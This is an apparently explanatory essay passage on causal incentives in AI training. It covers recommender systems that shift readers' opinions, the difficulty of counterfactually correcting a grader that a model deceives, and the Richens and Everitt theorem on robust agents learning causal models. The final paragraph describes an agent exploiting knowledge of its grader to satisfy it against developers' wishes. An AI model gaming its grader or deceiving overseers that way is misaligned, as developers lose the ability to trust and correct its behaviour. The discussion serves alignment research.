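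The system may still use what it knows about readers' opinions to choose articles they will like, but it no longer has an incentive to change those opinions. It could still change them by accident. If a conspiracy story gets six clicks today and would get six tomorrow even from readers whose opinions hadn't changed, it scores 12 and the system chooses it, regardless of how it affects the people who read it.

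The designer also needs a causal model good enough to estimate what opinions would have been. Readers' opinions are difficult to estimate this way, and graders' are probably harder. To stop a model from benefiting from deceiving its grader, the developers would have to estimate the verdict the grader would have given without the deception. If they could do that reliably, they could use the estimate to correct the grader directly.

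### What a robust agent has to know

In a 2024 paper, Richens and Everitt proved that any agent that performs nearly as well as possible under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The closer its performance is to the best possible, the more accurate the model must be. This theorem may seem to favour limiting AI systems to decisions based on causes.

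An agent can learn a causal model and still use features that are not causes. Suppose a hospital starts giving every patient a drug that suppresses fever. An agent that knows pneumonia causes fever, and knows what the drug does, will stop treating a normal temperature as evidence against pneumonia in that hospital but keep using temperature everywhere else. An agent limited to the causes of pneumonia would ignore temperature in every hospital and make worse diagnoses in most of them. Fokoué states a stronger theorem, that predictors do well everywhere only if they avoid spurious features and use causal ones. But in the proof, any feature with an unchanging relation to the outcome counts as causal, so a stable symptom would count as a cause of the disease.

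Richens and Everitt's theorem also concerns what an agent knows, and a well-informed agent can have any goal. In reinforcement learning, the grader is part of the environment. An agent with an accurate causal model of its training would know how the grader judges its behavior and when those judgments differ from what the developers want. It could use that knowledge either to serve the developers or to satisfy the grader against their wishes.
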